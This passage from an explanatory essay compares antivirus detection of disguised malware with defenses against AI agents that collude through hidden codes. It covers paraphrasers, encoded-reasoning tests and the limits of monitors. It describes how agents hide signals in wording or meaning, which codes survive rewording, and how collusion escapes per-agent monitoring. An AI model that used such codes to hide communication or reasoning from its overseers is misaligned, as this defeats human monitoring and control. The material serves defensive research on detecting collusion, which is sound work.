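To test the accuracy of the matching, the researchers used harmless functions as stand-ins for viruses. They took 15,429 different functions from 572 Linux programs, searched for each one in the whole collection and got 55,606 matches. A second method, which compared the instructions themselves, confirmed 96.5% of these. They checked 50 of the other 1,971 by hand. Five were wrong, 44 were right or nearly so, and one was too large to judge. If those 50 were typical, about 200 matches, or 0.4% of the total, were wrong. None of this code had mutated, so the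 test doesn't show how often the method would find a disguised virus.

Three of the five errors were different functions with small graphs that looked alike. This can easily happen because different operations can share a label. A function that calculates price + tax and one that calculates price − discount can both become a single node labeled "integer arithmetic". If two harmless programs have the same normal form, a virus scanner won't flag either, because neither matches a signature. But if a virus also has that form, the scanner will flag both harmless programs. The researchers had already left out graphs with five or fewer nodes for this reason, so the method can't recognize a virus that small.

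A normalizer that discards more detail can group more variants of a program together, but it also merges more unrelated programs with them. In the extreme case, a normalizer that reduced every program to the same form would give a scanner 100% recall and a 100% false-alarm rate.

### Why no normal form is perfect

Lowest terms are a perfect normal form for fractions, because two fractions are equal exactly when their lowest terms match. A perfect normal form for programs would be the same for two programs exactly when they do the same thing. No procedure can meet this standard for every program. The standard is still precise, though, and a paraphraser has no precise standard for rewording messages.

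The reason is a result that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. No general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect normalizer. Take any program P and build two others:

- Q runs P without showing its output, then prints "done".
- R runs forever and prints nothing.

No procedure can always give two programs the same normal form exactly when they do the same thing. If one could, it would reveal whether any program P eventually stops. Consider a program Q that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "done", and a program R that runs forever without printing anything. If P never stops, Q and R do the same thing and have the same normal form. If P stops, Q prints "done" and the normal forms differ. Comparing the normal forms would therefore show whether P stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine this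 for every program. Virus detection in general has a similar limit.

The same difficulty affects smaller tasks inside a normalizer, such as deciding whether a stretch of code is junk or whether a program can ever take a certain branch. Christodorescu and colleagues could only approximate these decisions, and a virus writer can exploit the gaps. For example, the writer can add a test that always has the same result but is hard to analyze. The normalizer then has to keep a branch that never runs, which changes the shape of the graph. Christodorescu and colleagues knew of such tests from research but had not yet seen them in malware writers' tools.

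Approximate normal forms still helped because a scanner doesn't have to normalize every program. It only has to make variants of known viruses similar enough for a signature to match them, without matching too many harmless programs. Bruschi and colleagues also argue that a metamorphic virus can't use changes that are too hard to undo, because each new copy has to analyze its own code before it can mutate again. Simile even simplified its own code, which would otherwise have grown with every generation. The argument isn't a proof, because one-way functions are an exception. But Evol's changes were reversible, and so were most of those in Simile's decryptor.

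## Paraphrasing messages to remove hidden content

A normalizer rewrites every copy of a virus into one standard form. The nearest equivalent for language is a paraphraser, a trusted model meant to reword messages without changing their meaning. If the two printer sellers' code depends on the first letter of a message, rewording the message can remove the hidden instruction while keeping the news about the delivery.

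Rewording a message has a different effect from normalizing a virus, however. When a virus rewrites itself, its behavior stays constant, and the defender is looking for that behavior, so normalization removes the variation and leaves the evidence. Rewording a message preserves its plain meaning, which here is harmless. It removes any code in the wording, along with the evidence that the code was there, but a code in the meaning gets through, and the monitor still sees only a late delivery. The first premise for borrowing antivirus methods was that something that matters stays constant under rewriting. That can be true of messages too, but the monitor may learn nothing from what stays constant.

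Defenders use paraphrasers either to destroy hidden signals before they reach the recipient or to detect them. They can try to destroy signals whether or not they suspect any, but the paraphraser has to remove every code that matters. To detect signals, they compare what agents do with the original text and with a reworded version, as some replay tests do. The paraphraser then only has to disrupt a code enough to change the agents' behavior, but it must not damage anything else, because that damage could look like evidence of a code.

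### Active wardens

Network engineers tried to remove hidden content from traffic long before language models existed. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) distinguishes a passive warden, which monitors traffic and reports anything suspicious, from an active warden, which can change or drop traffic. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) says that researchers had discussed active wardens for nearly two decades without publishing one that could stop steganography from crossing a network. Fisk and colleagues built one for use in a firewall. In 2001, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory was developing a system that would route all of a network's traffic through such wardens.

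Every packet of internet traffic begins with a header, which contains fields such as the sender's address. Some bits in the header don't affect how the receiving computer handles the packet, so a sender can hide a message in them. An active warden sets those bits to a fixed value in every packet, which erases any hidden message. Users don't notice the change, and the warden doesn't need to determine whether anyone was hiding a message.

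Fisk and colleagues call the standard for this "minimal requisite fidelity", meaning the degree of accuracy that is good enough for a communication's users but destroys covert messages. Published specifications define what each field in internet traffic means, so a warden can know which differences matter, and Fisk and colleagues conclude that it can completely eliminate certain covert channels. Pictures have no such specification. They can withstand noise that would break a network connection, but a warden can add only as much as people will tolerate. Ordinary language is more like a picture than like internet traffic, because nobody has a complete list of the differences in wording that matter to a reader.

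### Three bits per kilobyte

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information could get past a paraphraser. They were mainly worried about a model that hides steps of its own reasoning in its text. Models of the time were poor at this, so the researchers built the codes themselves, as programs that could call on language models. They hoped that these would be at least as good as any code a model might learn. Each test had four steps:

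1. An encoder answered a question and hid a random string of bits in the answer.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded the answer.
3. A decoder tried to recover the bits.
4. GPT-4 judged the answer's quality before and after the rewording.

Some of the codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably harming its quality. After rewording, almost none carried more than 2 bits per answer, and only the codes that harmed quality most carried more than 1. The answers were typically around a thousand characters long, and the researchers give the limit as about 3 bits per kilobyte.

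An average of 2 or 3 bits can hide occasional large leaks. Suppose a code puts n bits in something that the paraphraser will remove only if it recognizes it as suspicious. If the decoder and the paraphraser each recognize it a fraction q of the time, independently, the average that gets through is about

n × q × (1 − q).

With a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, this is 30 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.7 bits. But the recipient gets all 30 bits 9% of the time and nothing otherwise. Roger and Greenblatt dealt with such codes by also penalizing answers that looked suspicious. One such code, adjusted to avoid the penalty, still conveyed an average of 2 bits.

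They concluded that 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. That is plausible for reasoning, which takes many steps, but coordination can need far fewer bits. Three bits can distinguish eight options. At that rate, the printer sellers could send the one bit they need in about 330 characters, or a few sentences. A megabyte of messages could carry 3,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph of plain text.

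The result also depended on using a paraphraser that was too weak to read the code and preserve it, and so could be trusted, but was still good enough to reword a stronger model's answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo could do this for GPT-4's answers to math problems, where rewording barely affected quality. On a more varied set of questions, rewording cut scores by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt expected more problems as the gap in ability between the two models widened. A weak paraphraser may not understand a program well enough to know whether it can safely swap two steps. It may also recognize that the choice of an example could carry a message but be unable to think of a suitable replacement. One remedy is to penalize the stronger model for writing text that is hard to reword.

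Their codes were also fixed in advance, and nobody trained them to get past the paraphraser. Mathew and colleagues trained models against an overseer, and the steganographic collusion that resulted is a harder test because it developed with paraphrasing in place. According to *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026), neither oversight nor paraphrasing consistently prevented the hidden communication. So a developer that uses a paraphraser during training may teach its models codes that survive it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only at deployment. If the model performs just as well with the paraphraser, it probably doesn't depend on a code that the paraphraser removes. If training without a paraphraser produces encoded reasoning, the developer could train with one paraphraser and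 deploy with a very different one.

### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues tested which kinds of code a paraphraser can remove, using the loan summaries in which a hidden signal revealed whether the applicant was English or Welsh. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B to write summaries in each of six codes and to make loan decisions from them. The original model paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per code under each of two sets of instructions.

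Under the mild instructions, which came from a test that Anthropic had run on mathematical reasoning, the model had to keep every detail and not shorten the text. Under the aggressive instructions, it had to disrupt any code in the formatting, wording, sentence structure or invisible characters while keeping the meaning.

Before rewording, the trained models got every decision right. The table shows how often they were right afterwards, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It also gives the steganographic gap, which is how much more the summaries helped the trained model than they helped a sentinel that didn't know the code.

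| Code | Correct after mild rewording | Correct after aggressive rewording | Gap before rewording | Gap after mild | Gap after aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% | 52 points | 51 | 13 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
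| Neutral summary or invented concerns | 100% | 95% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Same facts as strengths or weaknesses | 100% | 100% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The last two codes hide their signal in the meaning of the text. In the "invented concerns" code, summaries for Welsh applicants raised concerns about missing information, such as a credit history, that the application had never included. Neither paraphraser disrupted these two codes much, even though the aggressive one replaced most of the two-word sequences in the text.

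The other four codes use formatting or wording, and the mild paraphraser fully removed only one of them. Partial removal may not be enough. After mild rewording, the "employment" or "job" code still gave the right decision 84% of the time. If a sender repeated the same bit in three messages and the errors were independent, a recipient that went with the majority would be right 93% of the time.

Aggressive rewording apparently left some information in this code. Decoding was 38% accurate afterward, so a recipient could do the opposite of what it decoded and be right 62% of the time. Anwar and colleagues tested only decoders trained on the original summaries, and a recipient trained on reworded ones might have recovered more.

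The gap was positive for all six codes before rewording, ranging from 27 to 52 points, so it detected the two that paraphrasing couldn't remove. The gap also helps show whether a paraphraser has removed a code, because damage that affects the trained model and the sentinel equally cancels out. The negative gaps in the table mean rewording hurt the trained model so much that the sentinel did better.

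Aggressive rewording also damaged the summaries. The original model compared 100 pairs of original and reworded summaries for each code. It judged that the aggressive paraphraser had damaged the content in 16% of them, and the mild one in 3%. The aggressive paraphraser changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, "12 years" to "a decade and a half", and $11,457 to "more than $11,000".

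The researchers ran the sentinel on 2,000 ordinary summaries that contained no code. Aggressive rewording lowered its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications it should have accepted, but fell from 67% to 59% on those it should have rejected, so a bank that used the paraphraser to stop hidden messages would have approved more bad loans. Exact figures for high expenses were often the reason to reject a loan, and the paraphraser had made some of them vague or dropped them.

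The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers taught the models these codes from clean examples, and a code that emerges on its own during training might be less regular and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also give a writer a lot of freedom in what to emphasize.

### Rewording only suspicious messages

One way to limit the damage is to reword only the messages that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams tested this on 104 answers from two small language models, with messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. When they reworded every answer, the recipient failed to recover the complete message in 103 of the 104. When they reworded only the answers flagged by a detector aimed at a false-alarm rate of 1%, they stopped just one message, because the detector missed almost all the answers.

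A more sensitive detector gave better protection, but it also made the system change 35 of the 104 answers that contained no hidden message. The sellers' marketplace would face the same choice between altering about a third of its honest messages and letting many coded ones through. An active warden for network packets avoids this choice because it can rewrite every packet without harming any user. Even the 103 successes may overstate the protection, because a recipient that misses part of a message can still learn something from the rest.

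### Why a code in the meaning survives

The more faithfully a paraphraser preserves a message's meaning, the more reliably it preserves any code hidden in that meaning.

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, prove a limit on how much information can get through in this way. They treat writing as two choices. The agent first picks a meaning, and then picks a wording for it. An ideal paraphraser throws away the wording and picks a new one at random from those with the same meaning. Whatever the recipient learns must then come from the first choice, so

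hidden information per message ≤ H(meaning),

where H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the choice. If the agent picks each possible meaning m with probability p(m), then

H(meaning) = −(the sum of p(m) × log₂ p(m) over all meanings).

If a seller's agent is equally likely to report that a delivery will be late or on time, H is 1 bit. If the agent is equally likely to raise any of four harmless subjects, H is 2 bits. If the marketplace fills in delivery times from its own records and allows no other messages, the agent has no choice and H is 0. An agent that controls the deliveries could still send a signal by making one late.

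The theorem gives a maximum but doesn't guarantee that agents can reach it. Motwani and colleagues think agents could never reach it on average, partly because a sentence can have several meanings. For example, "She has wings" may be a metaphor or a description of a bird.

A defender could also have the paraphraser change a message's meaning, but this requires knowing which changes are safe. Motwani and colleagues give the example of an agent that carries out tasks in an order that depends on events the monitor can't observe. The order may be a code or just the right order for the job, so a paraphraser that changed it as a precaution could ruin the work.

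A virus normalizer uses an exact definition of equivalence, so some of its changes can be proven safe. Whether two sentences mean the same thing, however, depends on who is reading them and why. For example, "more than $11,000" may be an adequate paraphrase of $11,457 in a conversation, but not in a loan application.

A marketplace could make its agents' messages more like network packets by replacing free text with a form that has a few fields. The agents could no longer hide a code in their wording, and they would have far fewer meanings to choose from. However, they couldn't discuss anything the form didn't cover, and they could still use a field for late deliveries to send the one bit they need to coordinate.

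A paraphraser can also target a code hidden in a message's meaning, but only after someone has identified the code, as with an antivirus signature. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, studied signals carried by habits of reasoning. They found that the share of messages recovered in full was 58 to 72 percentage points lower when the paraphraser was told which habit to remove than with ordinary rewording.

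### Paraphrase and distill

Anthropic has used paraphrasing for the second job, detection. Its test looks for codes in a model's own reasoning, so it doesn't directly test messages between agents. Fabien Roger, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, described the method in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025). If a model's wording or formatting carries part of its reasoning, rewording the text should make the reasoning less useful to the model.

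The obvious experiment is to reword the text while the model is still working on a problem. But a model may do worse simply because the text no longer looks like its own. In an exploratory test, making the model divide its reasoning into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%, even without any rewording. Roger instead used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output:

1. Collect 10,000 pieces of reasoning that led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in math.
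2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the model as it was before it learned to reason at length, on the original reasoning.
4. Train another copy on the reworded reasoning.
5. Compare the two copies on new math problems.

The two copies did almost equally well. Weaker base models also did about as well with the reworded text as with the original. Roger trained another copy to count to 3,000 before answering instead of reasoning. It did badly, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more text to process. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning played no significant role in the model's math performance.

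A reader objected that a paraphraser might replace one code with another. If it always turned numbered lists into bulleted ones and bulleted lists into numbered ones, the difference between them would survive, and a model could learn to use it. Roger replied that the paraphraser had made the style more uniform and had also varied it at random, and both should break such links. Roger guessed that it had broken at least 20% of them. The benefit from encoded reasoning could then be at most

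difference between the two copies ÷ share of the code broken,

which Roger put at about 7 percentage points. That implies a difference of about 1.4 points, since 1.4 ÷ 0.2 = 7. Reasoning as a whole improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

The 20% is the weak part of this calculation. In the loan experiment, mild rewording, with instructions adapted from Roger's, left the heading code intact and lowered the list code's accuracy from 100% to 96%, removing only 8% of its 50-point advantage over guessing. If rewording had broken 8% of a code in Claude's reasoning, a 1.4-point difference would be consistent with a 17.5-point benefit from that code. If it had broken none, the test would provide no evidence about that code. The paraphrasing model and the texts were different, so these percentages may not apply to Claude, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the guessed 20%.

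Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic used this test again in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They argue that either result is ambiguous. If the two copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the rewording and both copies learned it. If the copy trained on reworded text does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning. Equal performance could also mean that the original model had a code but 10,000 examples were too few for a base model to learn it, so neither copy used it.

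Roger had acknowledged some of these problems in 2025. The original post noted that paraphrased reasoning could be harder to learn from for reasons other than the loss of a hidden code. In the discussion below it, Roger agreed that paraphrasing wouldn't remove codes carried by meaning, and was more worried about those than about codes carried by wording. But Roger guessed that models of the time used both kinds equally little.

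The critique is strongest for codes in the meaning of a message, which the loan experiment showed can survive even aggressive rewording. A math problem gives a model less freedom than a loan summary does, but the order in which it tries different methods could still carry information. The original result remains reasonable evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't depend heavily on fragile wording codes in math, but it is weak evidence about sturdier codes or other subjects. Comparison with a sentinel has an advantage in those cases because it doesn't require the paraphraser to remove anything.

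### Training a paraphraser to reveal the code

A message with hidden content is more useful to a recipient that knows the code than to a sentinel that doesn't. A paraphraser can close this gap by destroying the signal, which makes the message less useful to the recipient, or by putting the hidden content into plain words, which makes the message more useful to the sentinel.

Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as a paraphraser to do the second. It reworded reasoning from the coin-flip task, in which another model had learned to write codewords such as "Sun" and "Moon" for heads and tails. The training rewarded the paraphraser when the gap was small and penalized it when the rewording changed the recipient's answer, so it couldn't succeed just by ruining the text.

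The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap. The sentinel gained much more from the reworded reasoning than from the original, and the recipient gained about as much as before. A comparison paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap helped the sentinel much less.

This is closer to what an emulator does with an encrypted virus than to what a normalizer does. If it worked on the printer sellers, "Tuesday's delivery will be late" would become "hold the price", and a monitor could catch that with an ordinary signature. It might also work on a code carried by meaning, because the paraphraser could change the plain meaning as long as the recipient still acted the same way.

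The experiment was much easier than that. The code had four words, the recipient was available throughout training, and every coin-flip problem had a known answer. The paraphraser was trained and tested on the same model's code, so the result doesn't show that it could reveal a code it hadn't trained on. To train a paraphraser for the sellers' messages, the marketplace would need many of their coded messages, a task that those messages help with, and a copy of the receiving agent that still responded to the code, which it usually can't get.

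## Recognizing malware by what it does

A virus that steals passwords can change every instruction in its code, but every copy still has to find passwords and send them somewhere. A scanner can recognize malware using a semantic signature, which describes what a program does rather than how its code looks.

A byte pattern matches only one way of writing code. A normal form can match many, but the scanner has to rewrite the suspect program before comparing it. With a semantic signature, the scanner looks for a particular effect anywhere in the program and ignores everything else the program does. One signature can therefore match viruses that different people wrote from scratch.

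### Templates

In 2005 Christodorescu, Jha and three colleagues built a detector whose signatures are small abstract programs, which they called templates. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007) explains how it works. A template refers to registers and addresses by variables, which can stand for whichever ones the suspect program uses.

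A template for the decryption loop of a polymorphic virus might look like this:

1. Set *source* to the start of the encrypted text and *target* to the start of an empty area.
2. If no encrypted text is left, stop.
3. Decrypt the value at *source* and write it at *target*.
4. Move *source* and *target* forward one place and go back to step 2.

Suppose a suspect program does the same thing but with variables named E and D. It also jumps between the steps, subtracts 3 from an unrelated variable X and adds it back, and includes a test that always gives the same result.

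The detector first pairs each template instruction with a program instruction that performs the same kind of operation. These pairs determine the renaming, in which *source* is E and *target* is D. The detector then checks that values are preserved from one paired instruction to the next. On the first pass, step 3 of the template uses the value that step 1 gave to *source*, so E must still have that value when the program reaches its decryption instruction. It does, because only the jumps, the test and the changes to X come in between, and none of them affects E. If every other value passes the same check, the program matches. If the junk had added 3 to E without subtracting it again, the program would decrypt from the wrong place, and the detector would reject the match.

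One template covers any choice of registers, any arrangement of the code and any amount of junk code. But some harmless programs also decrypt themselves when they start, so an analyst who wants few false alarms has to add more of the virus's behavior to the template.

The method is also slow. Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues (2009), in *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host*, write that most advanced methods of analyzing code without running it take minutes per program. At two minutes per program, scanning a disk with 10,000 programs would take two weeks. These methods also have trouble with packed malware.

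### Proving which disguises a detector can handle

A test on captured viruses shows only how a detector performs on those viruses. Dalla Preda and colleagues wanted to prove which kinds of disguise a detector can handle. Let M be a piece of malware, O a method of disguising programs, and O(M) the disguised version of M. The detector's answer D(P, M) is 1 if it reports that program P contains M or a variant of it, and 0 if it doesn't. They define two properties:

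- The detector is **complete** for O if, for every M, D(P, M) = 1 whenever P contains O(M).
- The detector is **sound** for O if, for every M, P contains O(M) whenever D(P, M) = 1.

A detector is complete for a given disguise if it catches all malware that uses it, and sound if it raises no false alarms. A detector that is complete for one disguise can still miss malware that uses another.

The proofs assume that the analysis tools the detector depends on are perfect. The template detector needs one tool to work out the program's control-flow graph and another to decide whether a stretch of code leaves a value unchanged. No real tool can always do the second job. So the proofs can rule out errors in the matching, but a real detector may still fail because one of its tools produced a wrong result.

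Dalla Preda and colleagues describe a program by the sequence of values that its variables and memory take as it runs. For example, suppose a program sets a to 5, sets b to 8, and then adds b to a. A disguised copy also adds 1 to b and takes it away again:

| | Values of (a, b) after each step |
|---|---|
| Original | (5, –), (5, 8), (13, 8) |
| Disguised | (5, –), (5, 8), (5, 9), (5, 8), (13, 8) |

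The original three states still occur in the same order in the disguised copy. Dalla Preda and colleagues call a disguise conservative if this is true for every possible run of the program. Conservative disguises include inserting junk instructions, rearranging code with jumps, adding tests with a fixed result, and replacing instructions with equivalent ones. In theory, a detector that looks for the original sequence of states is sound and complete for any combination of these.

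Renaming variables is not conservative, because it changes a state with a = 5 into one with, for example, q = 5. The remedy is to name the variables V1, V2 and so on, in the order the program sets them. This is a normal form for the names alone. If the renaming meets a condition on how it treats the two branches of a test, this also gives a sound and complete detector.

Completeness is easier to guarantee than soundness. A detector is complete for a disguise if it compares only properties that the disguise never changes. A detector that ignored every property would also be complete, but it would be useless, like a normalizer that reduces every program to the same form. Dalla Preda and colleagues found no comparable general condition that guarantees soundness.

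They then applied this theory to the template detector, which its inventors had already proved sound. They found it complete for rearranged code, junk code and renaming, but not for equivalent instructions, because it compares the operations themselves as well as their effects. If a template contains x = x × 2 and the virus uses x = x + x, the result is the same, but the detector finds no multiplication to match.

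According to *MetaHunt* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), replacing instructions with equivalent ones is also harder to undo than other metamorphic changes. The paper's tool compares results instead of operations. It treats the input to a short stretch of code as an unknown number i and works out a formula for the output. One example flips every bit of i, which gives −i − 1, and then adds 1. Another flips every bit twice, which gives i, and then reverses the sign. Both formulas simplify to −i, and an automatic theorem prover can confirm that they agree for every i.

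Wang and colleagues ran MetaHunt on 1,400 variants from nine metamorphic engines. After a reasonable time, further variants added little or no new equivalent code, because each engine has a limited stock of substitutions. Simile's stock contained 94 alternative sequences. But MetaHunt is a tool for studying engines, and its comparisons are slow because they use theorem proving.

### Graphs of system calls

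A detector can avoid the problem of equivalent instructions by recording only a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. A program makes one whenever it opens a file, sends data over the network or starts another program. A virus writer can rewrite the code between the calls, but the virus still needs the calls to do its work.

Kolbitsch and colleagues used behavior graphs as signatures. Each node is a system call, and an arrow connects two calls if the second uses something that the first returned. Unrelated calls have no arrow between them, so their order doesn't matter. A list of calls in the order they occurred would be a poor signature, because a virus writer can easily reorder unrelated calls or add useless ones.

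The graph for the Netsky worm shows it copying itself. The worm looks up the name of its own program file, opens that file, and creates another in the Windows folder with a name that sounds like antivirus software. It then writes its own code into the new file. Plenty of programs open one file and create another, but few copy themselves into the Windows folder. The arrows in the graph distinguish this self-copying from ordinary opening and creating of files.

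To build a graph, Kolbitsch and colleagues ran a malware sample in Anubis, the sandbox they later used to study stalling malware. Anubis labeled every byte that a system call returned and followed the labels through the program, which showed where each later call got its data. Following labels is too slow for a user's computer, so they converted each connection between calls into a formula for predicting the later call. Suppose a worm names its new file by adding ".exe" to the time. If it asks for the time and gets 1015, the formula predicts that it will create "1015.exe". The scanner only has to compare the prediction with the name the program uses.

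The scanner reports malware when a program completes a chain of connected calls that ends in a significant action, such as writing to a file, sending data or starting a program. At least one connection in the chain must involve a calculation more complicated than copying a value.

Kolbitsch and colleagues built graphs from 300 malware samples, 50 from each of six families. The antivirus company Kaspersky divided these samples into 102 variants, but 44 samples provided all the graphs the scanner needed. The scanner then detected 168 of 263 other samples, or 64%. It detected 92% of the 155 that belonged to a variant in the first set, but only 23% of the other 108. Detection was lowest for the Agent family, at 10%. Samples in that family behaved very differently from one another, and the researchers suspected that some were mislabeled.

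The scanner raised no false alarms on five ordinary programs, including two web browsers and Notepad. When it no longer checked the more complicated connections, it flagged all five. Five programs are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the comparison shows that the calls alone were not enough to identify malware. The scanner slowed most tasks by less than 10%, although compiling a large program took 40% longer.

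This scanner monitors programs as they run normally, so malware can't evade it by waiting, as it can with an emulator. But the scanner can stop a program only after the program has carried out part of the behavior. Malware can also still avoid having a graph made of it if it evades the sandbox.

### Learning what is distinctive about malware

A graph from one malware sample can include behavior that harmless programs also show. Christodorescu, Jha and Kruegel (2007), in *Mining Specifications of Malicious Behavior*, therefore compared a piece of malware with a set of harmless programs and kept the behavior that only the malware showed. Fredrikson, Jha and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesizing Near-Optimal Malware Specifications from Suspicious Behaviors*, extended this to whole malware families with their system HOLMES.

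HOLMES first looks for behaviors that are common in one malware family and rare in harmless programs. It scores each behavior by information gain, which is how much knowing whether a program shows the behavior reduces uncertainty about whether the program is malicious. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and it also limits how much a paraphrased message can carry.

Take ten malicious and ten harmless programs, so that the entropy is 1 bit. Eight of the malicious programs and none of the harmless ones add themselves to the list of programs that bypass the firewall. Those eight are no longer uncertain. The other 12 are two malicious and ten harmless programs, with an entropy of 0.65 bits, so

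gain = 1 − (12/20 × 0.65) = 0.61 bits.

If eight of the harmless programs did it too, the gain would be zero.

HOLMES then has to combine the pieces of behavior it finds into a signature. For Ldpinch, a family of spyware, it found three: sending out information about which Windows fixes are installed, starting automatically with the computer, and bypassing the firewall. A signature that required all three would miss spyware that didn't bypass the firewall, while one that required only automatic startup would flag many harmless programs. HOLMES searches for a set of alternative combinations that together match as much of the malware and as few of the harmless programs as possible. One such set had 19 combinations, with an average of 17 pieces of behavior in each.

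Fredrikson and colleagues extracted behaviors from six malware families. They used 42 samples from twelve other families and 28 harmless programs to choose combinations of these behaviors, then tested them on the remaining samples from those twelve families. They repeated this ten times with different samples. The table shows the average results as they loosened the setting that controls how broad the combinations can be.

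| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 86.5% | 0% |
| 0.88 | 89.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.94 | 97.2% | 10.7% |
| 0.98 | 98.4% | 28.5% |
| 1.00 | 99.4% | 57.1% |

Two commercial products that also looked at behavior detected 43% and 62% of the malware. HOLMES had the advantage of training on samples from the families in the test, so its 86.5% detection rate is better evidence of how well it detects new variants of known families than of how well it detects new families.

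The zero in the first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the full collection had only 49 harmless programs. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, a test on 49 programs would still produce no false alarms about 22% of the time. The rates in the last three rows match 3, 8 and 16 false alarms among 28 programs, so the test may have counted false alarms on the same 28 programs that HOLMES had used to choose its combinations. Fredrikson and colleagues warn that their results may not generalize.

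### New, shared and irrelevant behavior

Someone has to identify harmful behavior before a scanner can look for it. Automatic learning reduces the work, but it still needs examples that someone has labeled as malware. HOLMES took up to an hour to extract behaviors from some families and 12 to 48 hours for some network worms. That is much faster than the roughly eight weeks that Fredrikson and colleagues cite for commercial products to catch up with new malware. *Automated Synthesis of Semantic Malware Signatures using Maximum Satisfiability* (Feng, Bastani and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that needs very few examples. It finds the most suspicious structure common to all known samples of an Android malware family.

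Comparing malware with harmless programs can also pick out behavior that isn't harmful. Many of the malware samples changed the starting value of the computer's random-number generator, and none of the harmless programs did, so HOLMES selected this as a sign of malware. A harmless program that changed the same value would look more suspicious than it should. On average, about 70% of the distinct behaviors HOLMES found were likely to serve a malicious purpose.

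Harmless programs can also do the things that make malware dangerous. An installer changes system settings and arranges for a program to start automatically, as malware often does when it first infects a computer. Fredrikson and colleagues asked an antivirus expert which harmless programs tended to cause false alarms, and included them in the comparison so that HOLMES could avoid combinations of behaviors that matched those programs. This helps only with the programs someone thought to include, and a new installer may behave differently.

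Malware can mix irrelevant actions in with the harmful ones, but a behavior graph can tolerate the extra calls as long as the harmful calls keep the same connections. In *Robust and Effective Malware Detection through Quantitative Data Flow Graph Metrics*, Wüchner, Ochoa and Pretschner (2015) measured how much data moves between parts of the system, rather than looking for particular calls. In their experiments on disguised malware, this method was more robust to false or reordered calls than comparable methods. A malware writer can still change how the program achieves its goal, for example by spreading in a different way. Kolbitsch and colleagues accept that their graphs would then fail, but note that such a change takes considerable manual work, whereas an engine can rewrite instructions automatically.

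### Malware in several pieces

All these methods examine one program at a time. In 2007, Eric Filiol described malware that divides its work among k separate files, each of which looks like an ordinary program. Moubarak, Filiol and Chamoun call this k-ary malware in *Developing a K-ary malware using Blockchain* (2018). A researcher who captures a polymorphic or metamorphic virus has the whole virus, however well disguised it is, but one who captures a single file of k-ary malware has only part of it.

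For example, one program might copy a company's customer records into a folder, as backup software does, and another might upload whatever is in that folder, as file-sharing software does. A signature for stealing customer records would match neither program, because neither does both.

The pieces can run at the same time or one after another. When they run in sequence, each piece may depend on the others, only some may, or none may refer to any other. Moubarak and colleagues report that the general problem of detecting k-ary malware is NP-complete. A proposed answer to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly. Trying every group of programs soon becomes impractical, because a computer with 100 programs has 3,921,225 possible groups of four and about 186 billion groups of eight.

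In *Testing Detection of K-Ary Code Obfuscated by Metamorphic and Polymorphic Techniques*, Harter and Rowe (2021) built a simulated keylogger and split it into pieces to test how detectable it was. They say that working out which pieces belong together is hard in practice and provably impossible in general.

Defenders can avoid checking every group of programs by following the communication between them. If the uploading program reads a file that the copying program wrote, a scanner can connect their behavior graphs with an arrow and check them as one program. Moubarak and colleagues also note that pieces that run at the same time or depend on one another are in memory together, where a scanner can find them unless other software hides them. Sequential pieces that never refer to each other are the hardest to detect, because finding one doesn't lead to the rest.

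Combining programs in this way can produce more false alarms. Ordinary programs often share files, so a scanner that follows every connection may treat much of the computer as one program. Legitimate backup and file-sharing software could also produce the same combined graph as the two programs that steal customer records. To tell them apart, the defender has to know whether the company wanted its records uploaded to that destination. The same question arises when several AI agents split a task.

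## Recognizing collusion from actions and model activations

When a malware writer splits an attack among several programs, no single program contains all of it. Collusion involves at least two agents, so a monitor that examines agents one at a time always faces this problem.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes blackjack games in which two AI agents secretly work as a team. One counts cards, makes small bets, and uses ordinary table talk to tell the other when the remaining cards favor the players. The partner bets heavily on some hands and sits out others. Each agent's behavior looks normal on its own, but the partner's bets rise and fall with the count, which is the evidence of collusion.

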